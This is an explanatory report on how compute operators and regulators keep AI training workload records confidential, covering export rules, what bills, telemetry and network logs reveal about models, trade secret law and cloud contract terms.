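# Confidentiality of AI training workload records held by compute operators and regulators

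## What training workload records are and who asks for them

Training workload records are data that a company running AI chips keeps about each job, such as which customer ran it, how many chips it used, how long it took, and how much power, memory and network capacity it used. AI developers often rent chips from a compute operator such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave. Some large firms, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centers. Operators keep the records mainly to bill customers correctly and keep the machines working. Governments became interested in the records around 2023 because the most capable models take so much computing to train that governments can tell from an operator's logs who could build one. Customers would rather keep these logs private because the logs can reveal information about a model's design, its training data or its developer's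 plans.

### How a training run leaves records

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. The customer first orders a hardware configuration, for example several thousand AI chips on a fast network. The operator assigns the customer a cluster, a group of linked computers called nodes, each with several chips. The customer then loads its code, its data and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the model's size and how fast it learns. The customer's software divides the work among the chips. Each chip computes its share of one step, the chips exchange results over the network, and the next step starts from the updated weights. These steps repeat for weeks or months.

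A large training run looks fairly distinctive from outside. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what operators can see and what regulators might ask of them, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected a leading run of 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant load, with regular traffic patterns between the chips and little traffic to the internet.

When a customer orders computing time, the operator creates an account entry, and when it assigns a cluster to the job, it starts metering its use. While the job runs, the chips, network switches and power equipment produce telemetry, meaning automatic readings of power draw, temperature, memory use and the like. A raw record is an entry as it was logged, traceable to one job and one customer. An aggregate is a total, average or count over several jobs or customers.

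The quantity that regulators have cared about most is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on a chip). It follows from a short product:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. The bill gives the number of chips and the hours, and the chip's data sheet gives the peak speed. Operators already charge by the chip-hour, which is why *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) called total operations a metric that they can easily obtain. If a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the operator can calculate from the bill and the data sheet that the customer used no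 more than about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If telemetry puts utilization at 40 percent, the figure falls to about 10^25. Even then the operator doesn't know what the operations were for, because the customer could have used them to train one large model or many small ones, or to answer users' questions with a finished model.

### The five categories of record

Heim and colleagues sort what an operator might hold into five categories, running from the customer's name down to the contents of the job.

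| Category | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster level | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
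| Node level | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload level | Code, data, hyperparameters | No | The question does not arise |

The evidence behind the third column is decent but getting old. Heim and colleagues relied on conversations, public data, the privacy policies of six operators, and six interviews with commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees said they often collect cluster-level and node-level readings to tune their services. Google and Alibaba have published data sets of this kind, which confirms that those two have collected such readings. A rule-maker would have to ask any given smaller operator whether it logs chip utilization today and how long it keeps the log.

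Workload-level information differs from the other categories because operators design their rental services so that they typically cannot inspect or retain a customer's code and data. Customers choose those services partly for that reason. However, Heim and colleagues note that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data, so an operator may still learn about a job it cannot read. The protection also depends on the operator and the customer being separate companies. An operator that trains its own models holds all five categories, and only its internal rules separate the people who run the cluster from the people who know the model.

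According to Heim and colleagues, operators share records in the first four categories with other companies to detect fraud and judge credit risk, with vendors for marketing, and with governments that present an enforceable request. This sharing usually follows a written privacy policy.

### What governments have required

Some official demands for information cover only a data center as a whole. European rules, for instance, require owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report the site's energy use, data traffic and similar figures. The US proposals of 2023 and 2024 went further, covering individual customers and training runs.

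President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and from the owners of very large clusters. The training threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also told the department to require US operators to identify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a highly capable model. Until then, as Egan and Heim observed, US cloud companies did not have to verify who a customer was before giving it access to advanced chips.

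The department drafted two regulations to carry this out. The January 2024 proposal would have required operators to run an identification program for foreign customers, much like a bank's, and to report certain foreign training runs. The September 2024 proposal covered domestic activity. It would have required developers above the 10^26 threshold and owners of the largest clusters to report quarterly on their training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports, but the customer identification proposal was also based on a January 2021 order, which he did not revoke.

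What the US has now comes from export control. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, changed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau. The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), concerns the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a license with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Three of them touch on rented computing:

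- The exporter must obtain from the company receiving the chips a description of how it checks its customers, and must submit that description to BIS.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users of the chips who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it will keep out military and other barred users, will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users whom the license did not disclose unless BIS authorizes it, and will not give barred users remote access to algorithms trained there.

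So the exporter reports names and procedures, and the certifications don't require chip-hours, FLOP or telemetry. The promise about weights involves slightly more than customers' identities, since a recipient can hardly keep it without knowing which of its customers train models and where the results go. BIS also reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include asking to see logs. BIS expected only about 100 additional license applications a year.

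The November 2026 rule reaches many more operators. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet fell outside export controls, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the new rule was meant to close that route.

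BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license to export advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. If a data center takes on such a customer after the sale, its owner or operator may need the license. Data centers that already served such customers when the rule took effect have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

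Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, counted at one data center or across several linked data centers that work as one. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips. Because the threshold measures capacity rather than use, a customer with 800 idle H100 chips would still exceed it.

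This makes the November threshold far lower than the one in the revoked order. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The November test also requires far less information. An operator can apply it with identity and billing records alone, as long as it knows who ultimately owns each large customer and how much hardware that customer can access. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so declining to look is no defense, and BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership.

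One exemption does depend on what the chips are doing. It covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on it has to know something about the customer's workload, whether from a written declaration or from telemetry. BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries and in another to power supplied to "an entity", so it is unclear whether an operator must count all such customers together or may test each one separately. The answer affects how operators must keep their records. Morrison Foerster urges the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so the details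 may change.

The November rule adds a license requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts shipments for US-headquartered companies if the exporter files reports. BIS does not describe any routine filing of chip-hours, power readings or other workload records. The rule also amends part 762 of the export regulations, which governs record keeping, so operators should read that part before deciding how long to keep their logs.

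As of December 2026, no general US requirement to report training workloads is in force. If an American developer trains a very large model for its own use in a Texas data center, neither export rule requires the developer or the operator to tell the federal government about the run.

### Four ways confidentiality can fail

Egan and Heim argued that oversight through operators involves no privacy trade-off, because operators already have the usage data. This is right about collection but less convincing about what happens afterwards. A billing record raises new confidentiality concerns once a regulator has a copy, and the operator may not be a neutral party.

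Operators can misuse the records themselves. Several of the largest train their own models or partner closely with companies that do, so they have a commercial reason to want to know what resources are used in training runs by rivals, some of whom may be their customers.

Lawful disclosure begins when an operator gives a record to someone entitled to demand it, such as a regulator or a court. The recipient may then pass it on, for instance to a member of the public who files a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Some statutes keep particular reports to the government secret, while other records depend on the Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

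Records can be stolen from anyone who holds a copy. Heim and colleagues judge that good industry practice protects customers' workloads against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups. There is little reason to assume that the logs are better protected than the workloads. A regulator that collects records from many operators also creates a single store worth attacking.

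Published figures can expose a customer even if no outsider has seen a raw record. Heim and colleagues suggest that aggregated and anonymized statistics could inform policy without intruding on companies' confidentiality. That may well work with hundreds of similar customers, but large training clusters have few. If two companies share a data center and the operator publishes their total use, each can subtract its own to find the other's.

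## Working out what a record reveals

The categories of workload record, from the customer's name down to its code and data, describe where information comes from, but they are a poor guide to how secret it should be. A rival developer could use a routine billing line to estimate the size of an unannounced model, while a technical record such as a list of firmware versions probably contains nothing a rival would want. Anyone who writes confidentiality rules therefore has to consider what a competitor could infer from each field.

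The imagined competitor should be a realistic one, such as a company that trains large models. Such a company knows what utilization its own runs achieve, how much text developers usually use to train a model of a given size, and how training software saves its progress, so it can infer much more from a number than a journalist could. It would most like to know the model's architecture (its size and internal layout), its training data, and what the developer plans to do next.

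A simple scale is enough for most purposes:

- **Low:** the rival could easily get the information elsewhere, or its estimates would stay roughly where they were.
- **Medium:** the field narrows an estimate but leaves several quite different explanations open.
- **High:** the field gives away a design choice, a data source or a future move, either alone or together with another field that the same recipient holds.

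Combinations matter a good deal, because ordinary arithmetic can turn two fairly harmless fields into a harmful pair.

### From a bill to the size of a model

Suppose an operator bills a customer for 20,000 H100 chips over 90 days, and a rival sees the bill. If the rival assumes 40 percent utilization, the product of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization is about

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

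The rival can then apply a standard approximation for the cost of training a language model:

C = 6ND

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

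Dividing 6.2 × 10^25 by 6 gives about 10^25 for the product of N and D. The bill reveals only that product, and a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute to train as a large model trained on less, so the rival has to guess the ratio of D to N. A well-known rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², which gives about 720 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. However, developers often use far more text per parameter, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, N is about 230 billion and D is about 45 trillion.

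Suppose the rival also gets a storage log showing that the customer's job regularly saved 3.2-terabyte files. These are probably checkpoints, saved copies of a run from which training can resume after a fault. A common format takes about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the parameter, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages used to compute the next update. Dividing 3.2 trillion bytes by 14 gives about 230 billion parameters. The estimate of 720 billion no longer fits, and the rival can conclude that the developer trained a medium-sized model on an unusually large amount of text.

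The log alone would have left the model's size ambiguous. If the files contained only the 2-byte working copies, the same 3.2 terabytes would mean 1.6 trillion parameters. But the compute on the bill would then be enough for only 6.4 trillion tokens, or four per parameter, and few developers would choose that ratio for a model of ordinary design.

A rival that works out a new model's parameter count from a record could estimate what the model will cost to serve, and roughly how low its price could go, before the developer launches it. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of 230 billion parameters needs about a third as much computing per token as one of 720 billion.

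The method can be checked against Llama 3 405B because Meta published the model's details. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the hardware as 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by six times the parameter count of 405 billion gives 12.4 trillion tokens, while Meta reported about 15.6 trillion. Two more weeks of training, or a utilization of 50 percent, would account for the difference. Someone with only the hardware figures and the parameter count would therefore have estimated the size of the training set to within about 20 percent.

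### How wrong the estimate could be

The largest error comes from mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. The N in the formula should count only the parameters active for each token, but a checkpoint contains all of them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. A rival that put 671 billion into the formula would underestimate the training data by a factor of 18.

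Suppose the customer's model in the worked example uses only a tenth of its 230 billion parameters for each token. The same compute would then be enough to train it on about 450 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. A rival would probably find 450 trillion hard to believe and lean towards thinking the model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, but could not be sure.

Not knowing a run's utilization has a limited effect on a rival's estimate of the model's size. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the utilization of frontier training runs at 40 to 70 percent. At 70 percent, the run in the example would have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross the 10^26 reporting threshold in the revoked executive order. That would have mattered a great deal to a regulator. It matters less to the rival because N grows only with the square root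 of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the estimate of N rises from 720 billion to about 950 billion. If the rival already knows N from the checkpoints, the whole error falls on its estimate of D, which rises from 45 trillion tokens to 78 trillion. An operator's log of chip utilization is more sensitive than it appears because it would remove most of this uncertainty.

A bill also doesn't show how precise the arithmetic was. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers train partly in 8-bit. The 90 days may also include tests, restarts after faults, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating those attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 6ND formula doesn't fit.

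Someone who has only the bill can therefore narrow the size of a dense model to between about 230 billion and 950 billion parameters, and can tell even less about a mixture-of-experts model. The bill deserves a medium grade. The checkpoint log deserves a high grade if it goes to anyone who also has the bill.

### What telemetry reveals about a model's design

It is less clear whether power and temperature readings could expose a model's internal layout. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call such readings privacy-preserving. They examined whether a monitor could distinguish training from other work using only the readings that Nvidia chips supply as standard. They collected nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which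 data entered and left the chip.

One study used readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from 30 seconds of readings, and did almost as well with five seconds. It was more than 99 percent accurate on chip models absent from its training examples. Deliberately disguising the workload reduced the classifier's accuracy, sometimes considerably, but retraining it on disguised examples recovered most of the lost accuracy.

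The classifier mislabeled about 3 percent of the non-training work as training. These errors are a confidentiality problem as well as a technical one, because a regulator might respond to a false alarm by demanding more records from a customer that wasn't training anything.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the readings as privacy-preserving because the monitor never gets access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters. They did not test whether someone could infer something about the model from the readings, and their paper gives two reasons for caution. It cites earlier research in which magnetic readings from a chip's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. They also withheld the average levels of power and memory use from the part of the classifier that separates training from inference, partly to keep it from overfitting to particular models, a precaution that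 makes sense only if those levels differ between models.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, tried to infer a model's design from power and temperature, two of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. They studied transformers, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer consists of a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, units that identify which parts of a text are related. For their main tests, they ran one model at a time on a single Nvidia A40, a data center chip, and took about seven readings a second for two minutes. They made 100 such recordings of each model, then trained a classifier on 80 per model and tested it on the other 20.

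The researchers first tested the classifier on nine models they had built. It identified the number of attention heads every time and the number of layers at least 96 percent of the time. On eight published language models from four families, it picked the right family 89 percent of the time on average, and 95 percent at best. Within the two families they examined further, it identified the number of heads or layers without error. For models that process images, it picked the right family about 85 percent of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when other jobs were running on the same chip.

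Chaudhuri and colleagues considered a customer who reads the sensors of a chip shared with another customer. They reported the problem to Nvidia before publishing. Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing (which encrypts a customer's work while the chip processes it) and chips divided between several customers. It also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose, and it approved publication. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested that chip makers could let only administrators read the sensors. This would stop other customers from reading them, but the operator is the administrator, so the readings would still be in its logs and in any copy it sent to a regulator.

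This weakens the claim that telemetry preserves privacy, though less than the percentages suggest. The classifier had to choose from a short list of models it had already seen, which would not include a developer's next model. In one of the two families examined further, it had only two published models to choose between, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The good results on the nine purpose-built models suggest that heads and layers leave a trace of their own, but all the models were tiny by current standards, and the largest published ones had about 3 billion parameters.

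A frontier training run also differs physically from these experiments because it spreads one model over thousands of chips, so each chip handles only a slice of it. An operator may also store only averages over many chips or several minutes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of research on hardware leaks, notes that varying inputs, mixed number formats and the scheduling of work add noise to such readings. It lists transformers among the areas that still need study. However, a training run repeats almost the same step for months, which would give an observer far more data to average out the noise. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether anyone could recover the architecture of a large model during training.

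Since the evidence leaves this open, a rule-maker should not rely on the phrase "privacy-preserving" when deciding who may see second-by-second readings. Readings from a training run on many chips seem to deserve a medium grade. Readings from inference on a single chip deserve a high one, particularly if the model is probably a variant of a published design. A regulator that only needs to know whether a job was training could ask the operator for that answer and leave the readings with them.

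Summarizing a job's readings does not necessarily make them safe. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which of 90 known models had produced each job's summary, which didn't record the order of events. They succeeded every time when they had earlier summaries from the same type of chip, and 75 percent of the time when they had them from a different type. They call their data "aggregate", but each summary covers a single job, so their result doesn't show that totals over many customers are unsafe. Their summaries also included the names of the small programs that the chip ran, which ordinary power and temperature logs don't contain. An operator that collects these names for debugging should give them a high grade and keep them out of routine reports.

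The clearest evidence from real training concerns network traffic. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, investigated why some customers' jobs ran slowly. For privacy reasons, customers refused to share how they had set up their jobs, so the operator knew only which machines each had rented. The researchers therefore used logs from the network switches. These logs record which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the data itself.

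Jiang and colleagues used one minute of these logs to identify 19 separate training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the teams that ran the jobs confirmed the result. They then worked out how developers had divided the training between machines in five jobs of 1,024 chips each. Developers commonly run several copies of a model side by side on different data, and they may also split each copy into stages on different chips. The researchers correctly classified every link between chips as connecting either copies or stages. They also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. Huawei has used the system on a production platform since October 2024.

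The operator used its maintenance logs to recover much of what its customers had chosen to hide, in order to help them. The tests used jobs from inside the company because outside customers' settings were off limits. But a rival could learn just as much from the logs. How a developer divides a model over thousands of chips is hard-won engineering knowledge, and the number of stages gives a clue to the number of layers.

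Someone with both the step timing and the bill can estimate the batch size, a hyperparameter that operators do not normally collect. If the run in the worked example took five seconds per step, its batch size was about 29 million tokens. The switch logs are incomplete because traffic inside a single machine never reaches the switches, but detailed network logs still deserve a high grade.

### Records that reveal datasets

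A developer may guard its data more closely than its architecture, because many developers use similar architectures but only one may have a license to a publisher's archive or a hospital's scans. Storage and transfer logs pose the main risk of revealing information about that data.

The amount of data a job reads from storage gives a direct estimate of D. If the software stores each token as a 4-byte number, 45 trillion tokens take up 180 terabytes. A rival with this figure and the bill could calculate N without seeing a checkpoint. If the job read several petabytes instead, the rival might suspect images or video, or several passes over the same text.

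Transfer logs can also show where the data came from. A rival who saw a single large transfer from a film studio's network a month before training started could infer that the studio and the developer probably had a deal. The studio also has an interest in keeping the deal secret, and its contract with the developer may require secrecy. Folder names can reveal even more, because customers choose them and may describe the data directly, as in "licensed-radiology-scans". An operator can usually replace such names with random codes before a log leaves its systems, without losing anything a regulator needs to measure computing.

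Readings from processors are much weaker evidence about datasets. *TranScope* (2026) compared how an Intel server processor behaved when small language models handled text from inside and outside their training data. Power draw differed by 2.6 to 4.5 percent, with larger gaps for larger models. A classifier that used the processor's internal activity counters could usually tell movie reviews in the training data from random sequences with more than 90 percent accuracy. However, random sequences differ from movie reviews in many ways, so this is easier than recognizing which of two similar reviews the developer had used. The method also requires feeding chosen texts into the finished model while measuring the processor, which a log of the original training run would not allow. The result is therefore no reason to treat training telemetry as a record of the dataset.

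### Records that reveal plans

Reservations for future computing deserve a high grade even though they contain no technical detail. Suppose the customer in the example reserves 60,000 H100s for 120 days from March 1. At the same utilization, it will have about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much as last time. A rival that saw the booking would know the approximate scale of the next model and that training would probably run until the end of June. The rival could bring forward its own launch, or try to reserve scarce chips before the customer needed more.

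A monthly count of a customer's chips gives similar information more slowly. Steady growth suggests a larger run or a growing service. A sudden drop halfway through a booking may mean that a run failed or that the developer ran short of money, which would matter to investors as much as to competitors.

Prices are also sensitive. The run in the example used 43.2 million chip-hours, which would have cost about 86 million dollars at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour. If the bill shows the actual price, a rival developer who sees it learns what the customer spent, and a rival operator learns what discount it would have to beat. The customer and the operator each have a reason to keep the price secret, so releasing it should require permission from both.

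Information about plans loses value faster than most technical information. The March reservation is most useful to a rival before training begins, and much less useful after the developer releases the model. The source of a dataset, however, may stay sensitive for as long as the supplier's contract lasts. A rule could therefore require the operator to review the grade of reservations and start dates after the release, without changing the grade of transfer logs.

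### Grading the fields

Before settling the grades, a rule-maker also needs to check which fields reveal others, because hiding only one of them may achieve nothing. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so if an operator hides the number of H100s but leaves in a reading of 14 megawatts for the chips alone, anyone can work out that the customer had at least 20,000. A rival that cannot see the size of the checkpoints can learn the same thing from the amount of data the job read. The operator should either hide both fields in such a pair or accept that the recipient will know both.

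The customer's name affects every other grade, because most of the inferences above are of little use to a rival who cannot tell whose run it was. But removing the name helps less than it would in bank or hospital records, because so few companies rent 20,000 chips at once.

The grades below are for a record of one large run, where the recipient knows or can guess the customer and the developer has not published the details. They are judgments based on the arithmetic and studies above, and the grade for second-by-second readings is the least certain.

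| Field | What a rival could infer | Mainly concerns | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Peak speed; often public already | Architecture | Low |
| "Training" or "not training" label | That a run took place | Plans | Low once the model is public; medium before |
| Customer's name | Who is behind every other field | Plans | Low alone; high with any field graded high |
| Number of chips and hours, finished run | Total compute, and so the product of parameters and tokens | Architecture | Medium |
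| Total power draw | Approximate number of chips | Architecture | Medium |
| Chip utilization | A much better estimate of total compute | Architecture | Medium |
| Second-by-second power, temperature and memory readings | Whether the job was training; possibly the type of model | Architecture | Medium for large training runs; high for inference on one chip |
| Names of the programs each chip ran | Which known design the model follows | Architecture | High |
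| Network traffic between machines | How the developer divided the work; timing of each step | Architecture | High |
| Checkpoint sizes | Number of parameters | Architecture | Medium alone; high with the bill |
| Total data read from storage | Number of tokens; whether the data included images or video | Datasets | Medium alone; high with the bill |
| Sources of incoming transfers | Who supplied the data | Datasets | High |
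| Dataset and folder names | What the data is | Datasets | High |
| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run; the operator's discounts | Plans | High |
| Reservations and start dates | Scale and timing of the next model | Plans | High until release |
| Monthly number of chips | Growth, setbacks, finances | Plans | High while current |
| Code, training data and hyperparameters | Nearly everything | Architecture and datasets | High; operators normally hold these only for their own models |

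## Protecting the records while the compute operator holds them

Most workload records never leave the operator's systems. Trade secret law gives them some protection, but a company can generally use what it has learned lawfully unless it has accepted a duty not to. Whether an operator has accepted that duty depends mainly on its contract with the customer, and standard contracts barely cover telemetry.

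### When a record is a trade secret

A US company can sue over the theft or misuse of a trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers nearly any financial, business or technical information, provided that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has independent economic value because others don't know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has a similar test, which member states apply through national law. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for federal juries in California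 and eight other western states, divides the US definition into the same three elements.

Whether information is legally secret depends on what rivals know. Until 2016 the US test was whether "the public" knew it, but Congress changed "the public" to people who could profit from the information. The EU test refers to the circles that normally deal with such information. Under both tests, the relevant person is therefore the well-informed competitor used above to grade the fields. The type of chip will often be too widely known to qualify. The number of chips and hours in a finished run will usually qualify, unless the developer has published them, as Meta did for Llama 3. A log can also qualify as a whole when rivals know some of its entries, because the US definition includes compilations and the EU definition covers a particular combination of known parts.

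Developers' own secrecy is good evidence that the information in workload records is valuable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The EU's AI Act also limits who must be given such details. Developers of general-purpose models must document training compute, training time and energy use, and give these figures to the authorities on request. They don't have to give them to companies that build products on the model, and the public receives only a summary of the training data. The model documentation form in the EU's 2025 code of practice divides the information the same way.

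This evidence won't prove the value of every field. A legislature may keep a figure from the public because few people need it, and Meta's openness suggests that the same number is worth more to some developers than to others. In court, a developer would have to explain what a rival could do with the particular record. The explanation is easy for a checkpoint log that reveals the size of an unreleased model, and much harder for a list of firmware versions. The directive excludes trivial information, but its preamble mentions business plans and information on customers and suppliers, so a reservation for future chips could qualify for protection.

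The third element, reasonable measures, allows a developer to run its work on other companies' machines but requires some care about the terms. A careful customer would have a contract that covers telemetry as well as code, limit which of its employees can open the usage dashboard, and give its folders and jobs neutral names. A careful operator would restrict access to the logs, record who reads them, and bind its maintenance contractors to the same rules. If a developer calls its batch size a trade secret but has agreed to let the operator use network logs for any purpose, a defendant will point to that agreement first.

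### Who owns the secret

The operator's switches create the network log, and the operator controls the file. But the pattern in the log results from how the customer chose to divide its model among the chips, so it helps to distinguish the file from what someone could learn from it.

Under the United States Code, the owner of a trade secret is whoever holds rightful title to it or a license in it. A developer that worked out how to split a model over thousands of chips has a good claim to that method, even if an operator's log reveals it. The operator has a good claim to its own network design and failure rates. Ownership of a negotiated price is harder to assign, since both companies agreed on it and both want it kept secret. A contract can settle such cases by naming an owner for each kind of record.

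The EU directive refers instead to a "holder", meaning whoever lawfully controls the secret. It prohibits unauthorized copying of electronic files from which someone can deduce a trade secret, a description that fits telemetry well, but the holder must lawfully control the files. If a thief copies switch logs from an operator, the developer whose design they reveal may not have controlled those logs. The developer could argue that a contractual right to restrict and delete the logs gave it control, or rely on the directive's wider ban on conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. A court might accept either argument, but a developer would be safer with the contractual right.

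An operator that studies its own logs is a harder problem than a thief. Jiang and colleagues showed that switch traffic can reveal how a job divides its model, and an operator obtains that traffic lawfully. US law does not treat reverse engineering or other lawful means of acquisition as improper. The directive also allows a company to study an object it lawfully possesses, unless it has a valid duty to limit what it learns. But both laws prohibit using or disclosing a secret in breach of a duty to protect it. A developer that wants to stop its operator from learning from the logs therefore needs the operator to promise not to.

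### What the cloud contracts cover

The large operators make strong promises to protect customer data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article on the constitutional limits of government monitoring, compares the published policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and responds only to valid legal process. Google's terms are less explicit because they allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

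These promises depend on what counts as content or customer data. The table summarizes the standard terms as they stood in 2025.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data | What the customer transfers to AWS for processing or storage, and the results computed from it | Data, files and software that the customer provides through the service | Data that the customer or its users provide through the service |
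| Usage and operating data | Mostly outside the definition of content | Mostly outside customer data; Microsoft may calculate statistics for purposes such as capacity planning and product strategy | A separate category, "service data", which Google may use to maintain and improve its services |
| Notice of a government or court demand for protected data | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Yes, with a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency |

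In the worked example, the developer's code, dataset and checkpoints are clearly protected data. On a plain reading, the power measurements, chip utilization and switch traffic are not, because the operator's equipment generated them while the job ran and the customer never provided or transferred them. Google's notice widens this gap because it defines service data as personal information. A cluster's power draw is hardly personal information, so it may fall into neither of Google's categories.

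The contents of a checkpoint are protected, but it is less clear whether its size is. Names may not be protected either. Amazon's documentation warns customers not to put confidential information in tags or name fields, because Amazon may use that text in billing or diagnostic logs. A revealing folder name could therefore end up in a log even if nobody opened the folder.

The gap affects notice as well as use. If an operator receives a subpoena for switch logs, its promise to warn the customer may not apply. Microsoft's terms are somewhat better because its promise also covers other data that counts as the customer's confidential information under their agreement, so a customer could argue that telemetry qualifies.

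A large developer will usually negotiate its own contract, so a rule-maker should ask to see that contract rather than rely on the published terms. The rule-maker should define operational data as everything the operator records about the customer's jobs and anything inferred from those records. The operator could use this data for billing, maintenance, security and legal compliance, but not to plan or build its own models. The operator should give the customer the same notice of a demand for operational data as it gives of a demand for the customer's content.

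A total ban on collection would be impractical because operators need these records for billing and maintenance. According to Heim and colleagues, operators also use some of them for marketing. That use should be the easiest for a customer to rule out.

### When the operator is also a competitor

A promise not to use telemetry for product planning matters most when the operator sells a rival product. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, demanded documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. All three operators also develop their own models. The FTC's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, describes what the operators could learn.

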